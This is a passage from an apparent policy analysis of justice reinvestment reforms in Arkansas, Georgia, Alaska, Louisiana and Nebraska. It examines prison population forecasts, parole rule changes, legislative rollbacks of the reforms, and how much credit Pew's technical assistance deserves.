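The effect was immediate. Ware and Ocker found that the parole board held an average of 29 revocation hearings a month in early 2013 and 170 a month in the second half of the year. About three-quarters of hearings ended in revocation throughout the year, so revocations rose because the board saw far more people. The number of parolees returning to prison each month rose from 142 in the spring to 482 in the summer. Open Philanthropy reports that the prison population grew by about 1,400 in the three months to September.

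By the end of the year the prison population had reached 17,211, an increase of 17.7 percent and about twice the largest annual rise of the previous 15 years. Judges had also started sending more people to prison for new crimes such as theft and drug possession. Reported crime had been falling, so Ware and Ocker concluded that policy choices were the most likely cause of the growth. They estimated that the extra parole returns alone would eventually fill 2,565 beds, slightly more than Pew had expected the entire law to save in its first year.

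The change was also faster than forecasters expected. In June 2013, JFA Associates projected 15,124 prisoners for that December, 2,087 fewer than the actual number. If a forecast can miss by that much in six months, legislators should be careful with one that covers five or ten years.

Act 570 was not clearly to blame for the murder. The Urban Institute, which was JRI's official assessor and so not disinterested, calls the case unrelated to the law's provisions. Two columns by the Arkansas journalist Roy Ockert partly support this view. In *State's parole system has had problems for several years*, Ockert traced the lax treatment of parolees to a supposedly temporary 2007 memorandum. In *Senator points to 2009 law as root of parole system problems*, he left open whether Act 570 was directly responsible but wrote that the situation had since become worse.

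Benny Magness, who chaired the Board of Corrections, was more critical of the law. In the Arkansas Advocate's *Overcrowded* (2025), he said that it did what it was designed to do but was "too lenient" on probation and parole violations. Magness had some incentive to blame the law, because his board oversaw the agency that had failed to act on Dennis. But he also accepted some of the blame, saying "We were lax, and now we're paying for it" (Associated Press, 2014).

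The Board of Corrections had not been on the working group, a serious omission because the board could undo much of the law's effect without asking the legislature. The Urban Institute thought the board could have contributed advice and support if the providers had involved it earlier. Including the board probably would not have prevented the reversal, though, since Magness recalled that everyone, including legislators and parole officers, was telling the board that parole had become too lax.

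Tennille also said that parole officers tended to send people back to prison for any violation, because the press would blame them if someone they had left free committed a crime. The reform relied on training officers to be more selective, but the legislature had provided less money for this than he thought ideal. After the murder, officers had even more reason to be cautious.

The law was also losing its defenders because Arkansas had strict term limits. Tennille estimated that about a third of the state's 135 legislators were new each session. By 2014 some of those who had worked on Act 570 had left, and officials told the Urban Institute that they expected challenges to parts of it.

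### A second reform and a law in the other direction

By 2015 nearly 3,000 state prisoners were waiting in county jails, and the Board of Corrections relaxed some of its new rules. In July the new governor, Asa Hutchinson, the chief justice and the leaders of both legislative chambers asked for JRI's help again. This time the CSG Justice Center provided it.

The CSG Justice Center's overview, *Justice Reinvestment in Arkansas* (2016), gives a baseline forecast of 25,448 prisoners by 2025, which would cost the state $1.3 billion in new spending. A year before that forecast, Ware and Ocker had projected about 20,000 for the end of 2024. Their main scenario kept admissions flat at the 2013 level, while the newer forecast had admissions growing by 1.2 percent a year from a higher starting point.

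In 2017 the legislature passed a second justice reinvestment law, but people returning from probation or parole still made up 45 percent of prison admissions in 2018, according to the ACLU of Arkansas' *Blueprint for Smart Justice*.

On 9 December 2025 Arkansas had 18,997 state prisoners, including 1,852 in county jails. This was about 6,450 fewer than the baseline forecast for that year, but the 2017 law can't be credited with the whole difference. The board began to relax its parole rules two years before the law passed, and the forecasters drew up the baseline soon after the surge, when admissions were unusually high.

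The prison population has been rising again since 2021, although admissions fell that year to their lowest level since the 2013 rules. Sentences have become longer and fewer people are getting out. The Protect Arkansas Act of 2023 will probably add to the increase, because it restricted parole and lengthened the list of crimes for which people must serve their full sentence. The corrections department forecasts that the Act will add 2,902 prisoners over ten years, almost as many as Act 570 was supposed to avoid by 2015. The state now plans to build a 3,000-bed prison in Franklin County, a plan that has divided the Republican majority in the legislature.

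### Whether reform would have passed anyway

To find out how much credit Pew deserved, Open Philanthropy relied mainly on interviews with two officials, Tennille in Arkansas and Representative Jay Neal in Georgia. Both said their governors had wanted reform before Pew began working with their states.

Beebe had already decided that reducing imprisonment would help with the budget. He asked Amy Grimes, his legal counsel for clemency and corrections, to look into what other states had done, and she contacted Pew. The legislature's main supporters of reform were the Black Caucus and its Democratic allies, but they had no concrete proposal and too few votes to pass one.

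Tennille thought a bill would probably have appeared without Pew, but that someone would have made cuts to the criminal code "fairly haphazardly", without knowing how they would affect the prison population. The state's own lawyers had too many other subjects to cover, and term limits left legislators little time to learn the code. Pew's staff could estimate the effect of each change and wrote the outline of the bill.

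Many members of the Black Caucus hesitated to support the bill because it did too little about unequal sentencing and about helping people after prison. The bill's supporters told them that they would probably get nothing if they held out, and that the law would at least produce better data for the next attempt.

Georgia's prison population had more than doubled since 1990, to nearly 56,000, and annual corrections spending had reached $1 billion. Drug and property offenders made up almost 60 percent of those entering prison. The state's council found that prison cost $50 per person per day, while a drug court cost $15 and its participants reoffended less.

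House Bill 1176, the 2012 law that came out of the council's work, graded burglary, forgery and theft by seriousness, revised the penalties for simple drug possession, and capped stays in probation detention centres at 180 days. The forecast for 2018 was 59,684 prisoners without the law and 54,690 with it.

Georgia's early results were better than those in Arkansas. According to Neal, the number of people waiting in county jails for a place in state prison fell from about 5,000 to 200. The Georgia Council on Criminal Justice Reform (2015) reported 53,383 prisoners at the start of 2015, already below the forecast for 2018. The council was describing the effects of its own recommendations, and how much the law contributed again depends on the baseline. Georgia continued with reform, and a later law let judges depart from mandatory minimum sentences, the subject that district attorneys had kept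 out of the 2012 bill.

Neal told GiveWell that Governor Nathan Deal, the speaker and the chief justice would probably have promoted reform without Pew, and that some kind of law would eventually have passed, though it might have been much weaker. The legislature had no outspoken advocate for reform before Pew arrived, and Neal said he wouldn't have become one without Pew's conference and continuing support. The state could not have afforded to hire a team to do the same research.

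Other accounts also describe Deal's early interest. FreedomWorks' *Georgia Governor Makes Emotional Case for Justice Reform at RNC Winter Meeting* recounts that he surprised Republican lawmakers in January 2011 by calling for a commission on criminal justice in his first State of the State address. By then, Neal and other Georgians who had attended Pew's conference had already been meeting to plan their own reform. The governor's interest and Pew's influence on the legislature seem to have developed at about the same time, and it's hard to say what either would have achieved alone.

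There are good reasons to discount both interviews. Open Philanthropy asked Pew to suggest people who had worked closely with it, and recognized that Pew was unlikely to name anyone who thought Pew unimportant. Tennille's wife had led the work on the reform at the communications firm Pew hired. Tennille did most of his work on the reform after the bill had been introduced, so he was not the best person to judge what the state would have written without help. He suggested that GiveWell also speak to Grimes and to Joyce Elliott, a senator in the Black Caucus who had wanted a broader bill, but Open Philanthropy's list of sources includes no interview with either.

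Neal had reason to be generous to both Pew and Governor Deal. He owed his role in the reform to Pew, and when he spoke to GiveWell he was running a state office to which Deal had appointed him.

Men whom Pew had recommended said that the governor was already in favour of reform and that some kind of bill was likely even without Pew. These statements are more credible because they did not help Pew. The men also said that Pew made the bills better. This is weaker evidence, since Pew would have hoped to hear it, but it is plausible because neither state had the staff to do the analysis itself. Open Philanthropy similarly thought that Pew may have done more to improve the bills than to put reform on the agenda.

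In Arkansas, however, a better bill did not lead to a better result. The analysts correctly found that prisoners were leaving late, but the law did not fix the problem, and the board's new rules soon outweighed any savings from the other measures.

Arkansas's leaders asked for help again in 2015, after most of them had seen the first reform's gains disappear. The help was free, so they had little to lose by asking. But Pew had not picked the people who signed the request, and the new governor was a Republican with no need to defend his Democratic predecessor's law.

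## Alaska, 2016 to 2019: a law passed with Pew's help and repealed

Alaska's legislators passed Senate Bill 91 (SB 91) in May 2016 with large majorities from both parties, scaled it back the next year, and repealed most of it in 2019. In Arkansas, by contrast, a state board undid much of the reform while the law remained in place.

### The request and the analysis

The legislature had voted unanimously in 2014 to create the Alaska Criminal Justice Commission, a panel of 13 that included legislators, judges, police, the attorney general, the public defender and a victims' advocate. In April 2015, seven officials from all three branches of government signed a request for JRI's help. They included Governor Bill Walker, an independent, and the Republican leaders of both legislative chambers. The commission became the working group, and Pew did the analysis with the Crime and Justice Institute.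 A philanthropic grant helped pay for Pew's work in Alaska.

Alaska had a multibillion-dollar revenue shortfall and had recently opened a prison that cost $240 million to build. The baseline forecast in the Alaska Criminal Justice Commission's *Justice Reinvestment Report* (2015) was that the state would run out of prison beds by 2017 and have 1,416 more inmates by 2024.

Alaska is one of six states that run their own jails as well as prisons, so the state pays to hold people who are awaiting trial. Between 2005 and 2014 their number rose from 817 to 1,479, while the number of sentenced prisoners rose only from 2,303 to 2,627. People awaiting trial accounted for 58 percent of the total growth in the number of people held.

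The average jail stay for someone facing a nonviolent felony charge had also risen, from 24 days to 44. State law presumed that judges would release defendants on a promise to return, but in a random sample of court files, judges had done this for only 12 percent of defendants, and 52 percent stayed in jail until their cases ended. Those who paid bail of $1,000 or more had first spent an average of seven weeks in jail.

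The analysts also found that sentences had grown by accident. In 2005 the legislature had replaced fixed felony terms with ranges that started at the old term. A first conviction for a class A felony, such as first-degree robbery, had carried five years and now carried five to eight. Legislators had written into the law that they did not intend to increase prison time overall, but the average stay for class A felonies rose by 80 percent. The finding was politically useful because legislators could shorten sentences and say they were restoring what their predecessors had wanted.

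In September 2015 the senate president, Kevin Meyer, and the speaker of the house, Mike Chenault, asked the commission for three options. The first would stop the prison population from growing, the second would also cut it by 15 percent, and the third would cut it by 25 percent. They said the state could afford new treatment programmes only if the reforms were large.

The commission sent legislators a single package of 21 recommendations rather than the two smaller options. It expected the package to cut the prison population by 21 percent and save $424 million over ten years. According to FreedomWorks' *Alaska Considers Justice Reform Recommendations*, the commission's chair, Greg Razo, asked legislators to treat the recommendations as a whole rather than choose among them. John Coghill, a Republican senator on the commission, told the Juneau Empire that the package would be "easy to stand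 behind" (*Criminal justice commission recommends $424 million in savings*).

### What the law changed

Coghill sponsored the bill, which included most of the recommendations, though legislators weakened some of them. For example, the Senate wanted to raise the felony theft threshold from $750 to $2,000, but the House settled on $1,000. The expected cut in the prison population shrank from 21 to 13 percent, and the expected savings fell to $380 million. The law was still more ambitious than the one in Arkansas, which was only supposed to prevent growth in the prison population. Alaska's was expected to fall from about 5,100 inmates to about 4,400, compared with a baseline forecast of about 6,500 for 2024.

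The changes to bail were the most complicated. The law required the corrections department to set up a pretrial service, whose officers would assess how likely each defendant was to miss court or commit a new crime. Judges had to release, without requiring money up front, low-risk people charged with most nonviolent misdemeanours and lesser felonies. For many other defendants, judges could require money up front only if there was clear and convincing evidence that nothing else would work.

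The table shows some of the changes to sentencing and supervision. It draws on Pew Charitable Trusts' *Alaska's Criminal Justice Reforms* (2016) and the Alaska Department of Law's review (2019) of House Bill 49 (HB 49), the law that replaced most of SB 91. The felony figures are the normal sentencing ranges, which judges could depart from only for specific reasons.

| | Before SB 91 | SB 91 (2016) | HB 49 (2019) |
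|---|---|---|---|
| First class A felony | 5–8 years | 3–6 years | 4–7 years |
| First class B felony | 1–3 years | 0–2 years | 1–3 years |
| First class C felony | 0–2 years | 0–18 months, suspended | 0–2 years |
| Most class A misdemeanours | Up to 1 year | 0–30 days | Up to 1 year |
| First drug possession offence | Felony | Misdemeanour, no jail | Misdemeanour, up to 1 year |
| Prison for technical violations | No fixed limit | 3, 5, then 10 days | No fixed limit |
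| Credit for 30 days of obeying supervision rules | None | 30 days | 10 days |

SB 91 caused the most trouble by changing the sentences for class C felonies, the least serious kind, which include vehicle theft. Most people convicted of one for the first time would go to jail only if they later broke the terms of their probation. The law also ended jail for the first two thefts of goods worth less than $250.

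Legislators planned to reinvest $98.8 million over six years, more than half of it ($54.2 million) in the new pretrial service. Many of the lighter penalties took effect in July 2016, but the service did not start work until January 2018. For that year and a half, Alaskans saw lighter penalties without the closer supervision that was supposed to come with them.

### The votes in 2016

The Senate first passed the bill in April by 16 votes to 2, with 12 Republicans and four Democrats in favour and two Republicans against (LegiScan, *Roll Call*). In May the House passed its version by 28 to 11, with both parties split (Peninsula Clarion, *House OKs crime bill*). Andy Josephson, a Democrat and former prosecutor, called the bill the worst he had seen as a legislator. Lora Reinbold, a Republican, called it the most dangerous. Several other opponents mainly worried that nobody could know everything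 it would do.

The Senate then accepted the House's changes by 14 votes to 5. The Alaska Senate's *Senate Journal* (2016) lists the five opponents, all of whom were Republicans. One was Mike Dunleavy, who had voted for the Senate's version a month earlier and later ran for governor on a promise to repeal the law.

Support outside the legislature was just as broad. Pew's list of supporters includes the Alaska Republican Party, the state's network of domestic violence and sexual assault programmes, and the departments of law and public safety. But Coghill told the Juneau Empire, in *Legislature passes crime bill to Walker*, that the law was probably a work in progress and that people should expect parts of it to come back for revision.

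### The rise in reported crime

The law's supporters made the first revision. Coghill introduced Senate Bill 54 (SB 54), which followed new recommendations from the commission, and the Senate passed it 19 to 1 in April 2017. The bill allowed up to a year in jail for a person's first class C felony and some jail time for repeated petty theft.

SB 54 also corrected mistakes in SB 91. The earlier law had removed the requirement that sex offenders serve probation, apparently by oversight, and an amendment had created a possible loophole for sex traffickers. SB 91 was more than 130 pages long, and these errors got through despite more than 50 public hearings and the outside experts' help. The mistakes gave opponents examples that anyone could understand.

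The House had not yet passed SB 54 that September, when the state published its crime report for 2016. Thefts had risen 16.1 percent in a year and motor vehicle thefts 48.7 percent. Nearly every other kind of crime had increased too, according to Rosengart's *Justice Reinvestment in Alaska* (2017), an article in the Alaska Law Review. A public outcry followed, and Walker put SB 54 on the agenda of a special session.

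The annual figures could not show whether SB 91 was to blame, because Walker had signed it on 11 July and it covered less than half of 2016. If it had caused the entire increase, thefts after that date would have had to be about a third above their 2015 level, and vehicle thefts about double their 2015 level. Monthly figures could have shown whether this happened, but people were arguing about the annual ones.

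Crime had also been rising before the law, and Alaska was in a recession and an opioid crisis. Murders and sexual offences rose too, although SB 91 had not shortened sentences for them and had raised the minimum for murder. This suggests that something other than the law was pushing up crime in general.

Some evidence did link SB 91 to the rise in theft. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2017), the Alaska Department of Law noted that thefts had fallen in the two years before 2016, then rose sharply in the year the law passed. It thought the law was probably not the only cause. That seems about right, and the law could have had a modest effect on theft, or none.

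JRI's methods were little help with this question. The analysts had forecast the number of prisoners and the cost of holding them, and the main promises were about those two numbers. Legislators had no baseline forecast for crime, so when crime rose, supporters could not point to an earlier estimate of how much it would have risen anyway. The commission's script for *Alaska's Justice Reinvestment Report*, its January 2016 presentation to legislators, included extra material on costs for the House Finance Committee. Savings were a good reason to vote for the bill in a budget crisis, but they did little to reassure victims of crimes such as car theft.

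### What prosecutors said about the evidence

The Department of Law's main complaint was about first-time class C felonies. It said that the commission had received no evidence that removing jail time for these crimes would reduce reoffending, and that no other state had gone so far. Police saw little point in arresting people for lesser crimes because they were released immediately. Prosecutors and judges could no longer use the threat of jail to push people into drug treatment.

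The commission had evidence for lighter sentences. Researchers had compared similar offenders and found that those who went to prison were no less likely to reoffend than those who received probation or another penalty. But these studies followed only people the courts had already sentenced, so legislators could not learn from them how other people would behave once they knew that a first offence would not lead to jail.

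Another, more relevant study looked at 23 states that had raised their felony threshold for theft and found no effect on property crime. But a theft below the threshold is usually still a misdemeanour that can lead to jail, so these states made a smaller change than Alaska did.

The commission had also argued that swift and certain penalties work better than severe ones, which is why SB 91 set stays of three, five and ten days for technical violations. The same reasoning partly supported short stays for petty theft, which SB 91 left out and SB 54 later added.

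The attorney general had signed the request for help and sat on the commission that recommended the change for class C felonies. Pew listed his department as a supporter. A little over a year after the law took effect, the department was publicly pointing out the law's faults, though it still opposed a full repeal and wanted to give most of the reforms time to work.

### The rollback and the repeal

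During the special session, the House added 28 amendments to SB 54 and passed it by 32 to 8. Fifteen Republicans, 15 Democrats and two independents voted for it, according to the names in the Juneau Empire's *House votes to partially roll back Senate Bill 91*. They included Chenault, who as speaker had helped to ask for JRI's help and for such large cuts, and Matt Claman, a Democrat who had said during the 2016 debate that the war on drugs had failed. Among the eight opponents, a Democrat thought the bill would cost money without making anyone safer, and a Republican thought it was too weak.

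The House had restored the old range of up to two years for a first-offense class C felony, which now matched the range for a more serious class B felony. John Skidmore, who ran the Department of Law's criminal division, warned senators that defendants would challenge this in court. Quinlan Steiner, the public defender and a member of the commission, said that they might win and that the courts could then go back to SB 91's rule. Senators could have sent the bill to a conference committee to fix the problem, but they passed it by 11 votes to 8, according to KTOO's *Alaska Senate passes crime bill, adjourns from special session* (2017). Anna MacKinnon, a Republican who had voted for SB 91, said that residents were calling for stricter penalties.

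The theft threshold went back to $750. The National Federation of Independent Business, which lobbies for small firms, had asked for that figure in 2016. In *Finally! All 2017 legislative activity comes to an end*, DeWitt, the group's state director, called SB 54 a huge victory. Shop owners bear much of the cost of petty theft but had no seat on the commission.

Walker signed SB 54 in late November 2017, about five weeks before the new pretrial service began, so Alaska started to reverse the reform before trying the part it planned to spend the most on.

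Dunleavy became governor in December 2018. His first attempt at repeal stalled in the House, and legislators didn't agree on the repeal bill, HB 49, until a special session in 2019. He signed it that July. His lieutenant governor, Kevin Meyer, had signed the request for JRI's help when he was senate president.

HB 49 did not completely restore the old law. Judges could still consider a defendant's risk score, but it no longer limited their bail decisions. A first drug possession offence remained a misdemeanour, but a second within ten years became a felony. Probation officers no longer had to recommend ending supervision early, though they still could.

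The state expected HB 49 to send many more people to prison and keep them there longer. When Dunleavy signed it, the legislature had not yet approved the money for this, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Gov. Dunleavy signs legislation to repeal, replace the crime reform measure* (2019). Prison costs had been the main argument for reform in 2015, but they did not stop the repeal.

### Agreement among leaders

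JRI's process was good at getting a state's leaders to agree, but those leaders could not commit anyone else. Three of the seven officials who signed Alaska's request in April 2015 no longer held the same posts that December, when the commission published its report. Walker was out of office three years later. Others, like Chenault and MacKinnon, stayed in the legislature but changed course when the public did.

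The police had two members on the commission, the head of the state's public safety department and a lieutenant from Juneau. Nobody represented the police in Anchorage, by far the largest city. Another seat may not have helped, since the Department of Law had one and its prosecutors still found parts of the law unworkable once they had to use it.

A smaller law might have lasted longer. The commission could have offered legislators the option that only stopped the prison population from growing, which might not have needed the change for class C felonies. But the same leaders had said there would be no money for treatment without deep cuts to that population, so the budget crisis that brought Pew to Alaska also pushed the state towards a law that was harder to defend.

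Louisiana's reform lasted longer but ended much the same way. In 2017 a Republican legislature passed ten bills based on recommendations from a working group that Pew had assisted, and Governor John Bel Edwards, a Democrat, signed them. The laws shortened sentences for many nonviolent crimes and made more people eligible for parole. Edwards had given up most of the proposed changes for violent crimes to win prosecutors' support.

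Jeff Landry, a Republican who had criticized the laws as attorney general, became governor in January 2024 and called a special session on crime the next month. By then, term limits had removed many of the legislators who had voted for the reform. The new legislature abolished parole for almost everyone who committed a crime from August 2024, and required most of them to serve at least 85 percent of their sentences. Louisiana had offered parole long before 2017, so in this respect its law became harsher than before Pew arrived. Because the new rules cover only crimes committed from August 2024, their full effect on the prison population will take years to appear.

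## Nebraska, 2015 to 2023: a working group that could not agree on sentencing

Nebraska's leaders asked for JRI's help twice, and the second time the working group split. Its members saw the same figures but disagreed about who belongs in prison and for how long. In Alaska and Louisiana, by contrast, the working groups agreed on a package and legislators passed it, but later legislators undid it.

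### The first engagement and LB 605

At the end of 2014, Nebraska's prisons held 5,221 people, 159 percent of capacity. The corrections department had proposed adding 1,100 beds for $262 million. State leaders of both parties first wanted to know why the prisons were so full, and they brought in the CSG Justice Center to help find out. The heads of the three branches of government co-chaired a working group of 19, which met four times.

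CSG Justice Center's *Justice Reinvestment in Nebraska* (2015) found that only 22 percent of felony sentences were to probation, and that its use varied by district. Among people with low criminal history scores, 45 percent received probation in one busy urban district and 67 percent in a rural one. The working group recommended probation for most low-level, nonviolent crimes, and more supervision for people leaving prison.

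Without the reforms, Nebraska was forecast to have 5,581 prisoners in 2020, or 170 percent of capacity. With the reforms, the forecast was 138 percent, or about 4,500 prisoners, and the state would avoid $306 million in costs. The legislature enacted the reforms as Legislative Bill 605 (LB 605) in May 2015, according to the National Institute of Corrections' *Nebraska's Justice Reinvestment Approach*. The new Republican governor, Pete Ricketts, praised the law in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Public Safety in Nebraska* for holding offenders more accountable.

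The prison population briefly stopped growing, then rose again. By 2022 it was about 5,500, close to what the analysts had forecast for 2020 without any reform. As in Arkansas, we can't tell from the total alone how much the law did, but it seems to have missed its main target. In 2017, prison admissions for the lowest class of felony were 83 percent higher than expected, according to the ACLU's *Facts and Policy Reforms for Nebraska*, which argues for fewer prisoners. Some Nebraskans blamed legislators for weakening the recommendations.

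### The second engagement

By 2021 Ricketts wanted to build a 1,500-bed prison, later estimated to cost $270 million, but many legislators thought the state could not afford to solve overcrowding by building. Steve Lathrop, an Omaha Democrat who chaired the legislature's Judiciary Committee, suggested trying justice reinvestment again. The Flatwater Free Press' *Despite overcrowding crisis, prison reform failed. Here's what went wrong* gives the fullest account of what followed. Before agreeing, Ricketts called Republican governors who had been through the process to ask about the Crime and Justice Institute, which would do the analysis.

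Ricketts co-chaired the new working group of 15. Its members included Senators Lathrop, Suzanne Geist (a Republican from Lincoln) and Terrell McKinney (a Democrat from Omaha). Don Kleine, the chief prosecutor in Douglas County, which contains Omaha, also took part, as did Tom Riley, the county's public defender.

The Institute found that the prison population had grown by 21 percent between 2011 and 2020 because people were staying longer, even though fewer were entering. The Omaha Daily Record's *Records Released in Review of Overcrowding in State Prisons* reports that minimum sentences had grown by 25 percent and that admissions with a mandatory minimum sentence had more than doubled. Time served for drug offences was up 42 percent. Judges often made people serve sentences for low-level felonies one after another instead of at the same time.

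Prisoners were also getting parole later. Hundreds of people a year served their whole term and left prison without supervision, which Nebraskans call jamming out.

The group produced 21 policy options and agreed on 17, which covered treatment, rehabilitation programmes, drug courts, smoother parole and closer supervision. The other four concerned parole for elderly prisoners and sentencing. Among other things, they would have reduced penalties for possessing very small amounts of drugs, ended some mandatory minimums for nonviolent crimes, and set criteria for when judges could impose consecutive sentences.

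Kleine and Geist opposed the sentencing changes. Kleine thought that making low-level drug possession a misdemeanour would undermine the county's drug court, which needed some way to make people confront their addictions. Geist was worried about public safety. Lathrop said Ricketts mostly listened at the final meeting. The group set the disputed options aside for later, then ran out of time. Its final report listed them separately as "non-consensus" proposals, which made it easy for opponents to identify what to remove from a bill.

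### The failure of LB 920

Lathrop put all 21 options into LB 920. In January 2022 Ricketts came out against the sentencing changes, and the county attorneys' association opposed nearly every provision that would reduce a penalty or allow earlier parole. Geist proposed an amendment to remove the disputed parts.

The state expected to have 1,300 more prisoners by 2030. The Institute forecast that LB 920 as introduced would reduce the 2030 prison population by about 1,000, and that the version with Geist's amendment would reduce it by 150. Ricketts pointed out that the group had agreed on 80 percent of the recommendations, but the Institute estimated that a bill limited to those would have had about 15 percent of the full bill's effect.

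Ricketts doubted this estimate, with some reason. The bill barely developed the agreed options. The working group had called for more drug courts, but the bill funded no new judges, and it offered parolees help with housing only through a pilot programme. A forecast for these provisions could not show what a well-funded version would achieve. Ricketts thought that keeping parolees from reoffending could free 200 beds or more. Lathrop replied that Ricketts's administration had not supplied the information needed to write stronger provisions, and that his budget included no money for them.

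Lathrop then spent nearly 30 hours filibustering the state budget to block money for the new prison, which annoyed senators who had wanted to amend it. Late talks came close to a deal on parole but broke down over sentencing. The administration's last offer was to adopt Geist's amendment, advance the bill and keep negotiating. Lathrop refused because he thought Ricketts would have no reason to negotiate once the sentencing provisions were gone.

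Nebraska's legislature has a single chamber of 49 members, and ending a filibuster takes 33 votes. On 6 April 2022, a motion to end debate on LB 920 failed with 26 votes in favor and 18 against, according to the Legislature's *Criminal justice reform measure stalls on first round* and the official *Recorded Vote* (2022). The chamber is officially nonpartisan, but nearly every Democrat voted to advance the bill and only a third of Republicans did.

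Conservative groups might have won over some of those Republicans, as they had in Georgia. But the Platte Institute, a Nebraska think tank that had supported reform in 2015, had moved on to other subjects. The American Conservative Union received a request for help midway through the session and decided it was too late.

### Disagreement over facts and over values

A disagreement is about facts if evidence could settle it, at least in principle, and about values if it would remain even after people agreed on all the facts. One way to tell the two apart in Nebraska is to suppose that the Institute's figures were all correct and ask which objections would remain.

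Ricketts's main objection was that a sentence should fit the crime, which he said was "independent of how many people you have in prison". On this view, saving 1,000 beds is no reason to shorten a sentence that was right to begin with. If the prisons are full, the state should build more of them or stop people from coming back. Lathrop thought sentencing law had to help control the number of prisoners. More data on what was filling the prisons could not have resolved their disagreement.

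Kleine's objection was mostly about facts, and researchers could test it by studying whether drug courts in other states lost participants after possession became a misdemeanour. Senator John Cavanaugh's argument about the drug provision was instead about what people deserve. He said that having less than half a gram of methamphetamine was not the kind of conduct that should send someone to prison. Geist answered that even a small amount could point to a serious problem, and that forced treatment might be the best response. Because she was talking about what would help people, evidence about drug courts would have mattered more to her than to him.

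The analysis did narrow some disagreements. Nobody seems to have disputed that longer stays were driving the growth, and both sides wanted fewer people to leave prison without supervision. The forecasts also made it harder to claim that the agreed provisions alone would solve the overcrowding.

Whether longer sentences make people safer was also a factual question, but the analysis did not settle it. Len Engel, the Institute's director of policy, argued that longer sentences had not made Nebraska safer, because reoffending rose as prison stays grew longer. This is weak evidence, since reoffending could have risen for other reasons, such as the staff shortages that had limited rehabilitation programmes in the prisons. A state task force later cited a national study in which people who served longer for the same violent crime were about 25 percent less likely to reoffend. That is also only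 a correlation, and most of the disputed sentencing changes concerned nonviolent crimes.

Both sides also cited Utah, which had passed its own justice reinvestment law in 2015, as evidence. Supporters noted that Utah's overall crime had fallen and that by 2019 its incarceration rate was 30 percent lower than Nebraska's, after being nearly identical a decade earlier. Ricketts cited a state report that found more drug offenders were reoffending. These claims could all be true, and people could reasonably disagree about Utah's reform depending on which outcomes they cared about most.

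As the dispute went on, some opponents began to doubt the analysts. Geist found the Institute's staff very professional but wondered whether they had an agenda that affected how they read the data. Ricketts said he had lost faith in them. Aaron Hanson, an Omaha police union official who took part in the talks, said the solution would not come from "hired guns from out of state". Engel replied that the Institute had analysed Nebraska's own data and checked the findings with the agencies that supplied it. This is a good answer to doubts about the numbers, but it does little to address Geist's worry, because JRI's providers did want to slow prison growth.

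### How LB 50 passed

Geist introduced LB 50, which followed her amendment to LB 920. She later left the legislature, and Justin Wayne, an Omaha Democrat, took over the bill and added to it. By then Lathrop and Ricketts had also left their posts. The new governor, Jim Pillen, supported the amended bill. So did Attorney General Mike Hilgers, who, as speaker, had arranged the last talks on LB 920. The county prosecutors still opposed it. The Nebraska Examiner's *Law and order debate features rare disagreement* (2023) describes this as an unusual split between them and the governor.

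At a hearing that year, prosecutors said judges should be free to decide when sentences run consecutively, but they also defended mandatory minimums, which limit judges' discretion. How to Justice's *Emotional hearing shows difficulty of reforming Nebraska's justice system and prisons* points out this tension. The two positions are more consistent if the aim was to keep long sentences available.

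LB 50 advanced by 28 votes to 8 in the first round, according to News From The States' *Major criminal justice reform bill limps past initial debate amid disagreements* (2023). The Nebraska Legislature's *Omnibus criminal justice reform bill approved* records the final vote on 1 June 2023 as 34 to 15.

The law's most important change was to parole. Nebraska takes about half off most prison sentences for good behaviour, and prisoners used to become eligible for parole after half of their minimum term. If a judge set both the minimum and maximum at ten years, the prisoner became eligible after about five years, just as the sentence ended, and was certain to be released without parole. Under LB 50, people with maximum terms of up to 20 years become eligible at least two years before their release date, so the same prisoner could ask for parole after about three years.

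Senators could vote for earlier parole eligibility without agreeing on what punishment a crime deserved, because the judge's sentence stayed the same and the parole board could still deny anyone release. Earlier eligibility also gave prisoners a reason to complete treatment, which Geist's side had wanted all along.

LB 50 did reduce one major penalty, the mandatory minimum for some repeat offenders, whom Nebraska law calls habitual criminals. It fell from ten years to three, but not for those whose offences involved guns, violence or sex crimes. The law left the broader argument about sentencing to a new task force.

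### What happened to the law

In September 2023 Hilgers advised that LB 50's earlier parole dates were probably unconstitutional for people already serving their sentences. He argued that they let the parole board shorten sentences, a power that belongs to a separate pardons board. The corrections director then stopped applying the new dates to those prisoners, and Hilgers, who had backed the bill in May, asked a court to rule on the provision. The earlier dates affected 1,794 people, 345 of whom would have become eligible for parole at once.

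A district court agreed with Hilgers in March 2024, but the Nebraska Supreme Court reversed the decision 13 months later. The court held in *State ex rel. Hilgers v. Evnen* (2025) that parole changes how someone serves a sentence without replacing it with a milder punishment.

Hilgers also chaired the new task force, whose 11 members included Kleine, Riley, McKinney, Wayne and Hanson, by then a sheriff. The Nebraska Sentencing Reform Task Force's *Report to the Nebraska Legislature* (2024) promised a "Nebraska way" of solving the state's problems. It proposed studying supervision after release first, then people serving less than a year, and sentencing last. Wayne told Hammel (2024), a reporter for the Nebraska Examiner, that members had worked well together but that he didn't know whether there was enough political will to get something done.

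Legislators reopened the habitual criminal provision in 2025. Carolyn Bosn, a senator on the task force, introduced LB 150, which would have removed the lower minimum (Bosn, *Introducer's Statement of Intent*, 2025). A committee amendment kept the lower minimum for people whose felonies were all drug offences or thefts. The bill, which by then covered many other subjects, passed by 43 votes to 5 (LegiScan, *NE LB150*, 2025). It also ended the minimum period of supervision after release for two classes of felony, although more supervision had been a main goal of the 2014 working group.

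Nebraska's prisons held an average of 5,872 people in the spring of 2024, about 650 more than at the end of 2014. That was 145 percent of design capacity, a lower percentage than in 2014 only because the state had added beds. The increase since 2022 was roughly in line with the growth the state had expected without LB 920. But this count came less than a year after LB 50 took effect, and before the court ruling extended earlier parole to people already in prison, so it is weak evidence of what LB 50 can do.

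The state is meanwhile building the 1,500-bed prison that Ricketts wanted. Construction was moving forward in June 2026, Kleiber reported in *Nebraska's new prison moving forward without major delays* (2026). The corrections department's 2023 master plan projected that the system would be 1,300 inmates over capacity even with this prison, according to a summary by KNLV, a local radio station.

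## Results across the states and what the help cost

The reforms in Arkansas, Alaska and Nebraska fell short of their forecasts, but those are only three of the participating states. The Urban Institute, the programme's official assessor, collected results from all the states that joined between 2010 and 2016.

### Fewer prisoners than forecast

*Justice Reinvestment Initiative State Assessment Report* (LaVigne, Bieler and colleagues, 2014) covered the 17 states that had passed laws by July 2013. Projected savings were up to $4.6 billion over periods of five to eleven years. Funders had spent a little over $17 million on the initiative by then, so the savings would far exceed that spending if the forecasts came true. Only eight states had had their new policies in effect for at least a year, and all eight had fewer prisoners than when they started.

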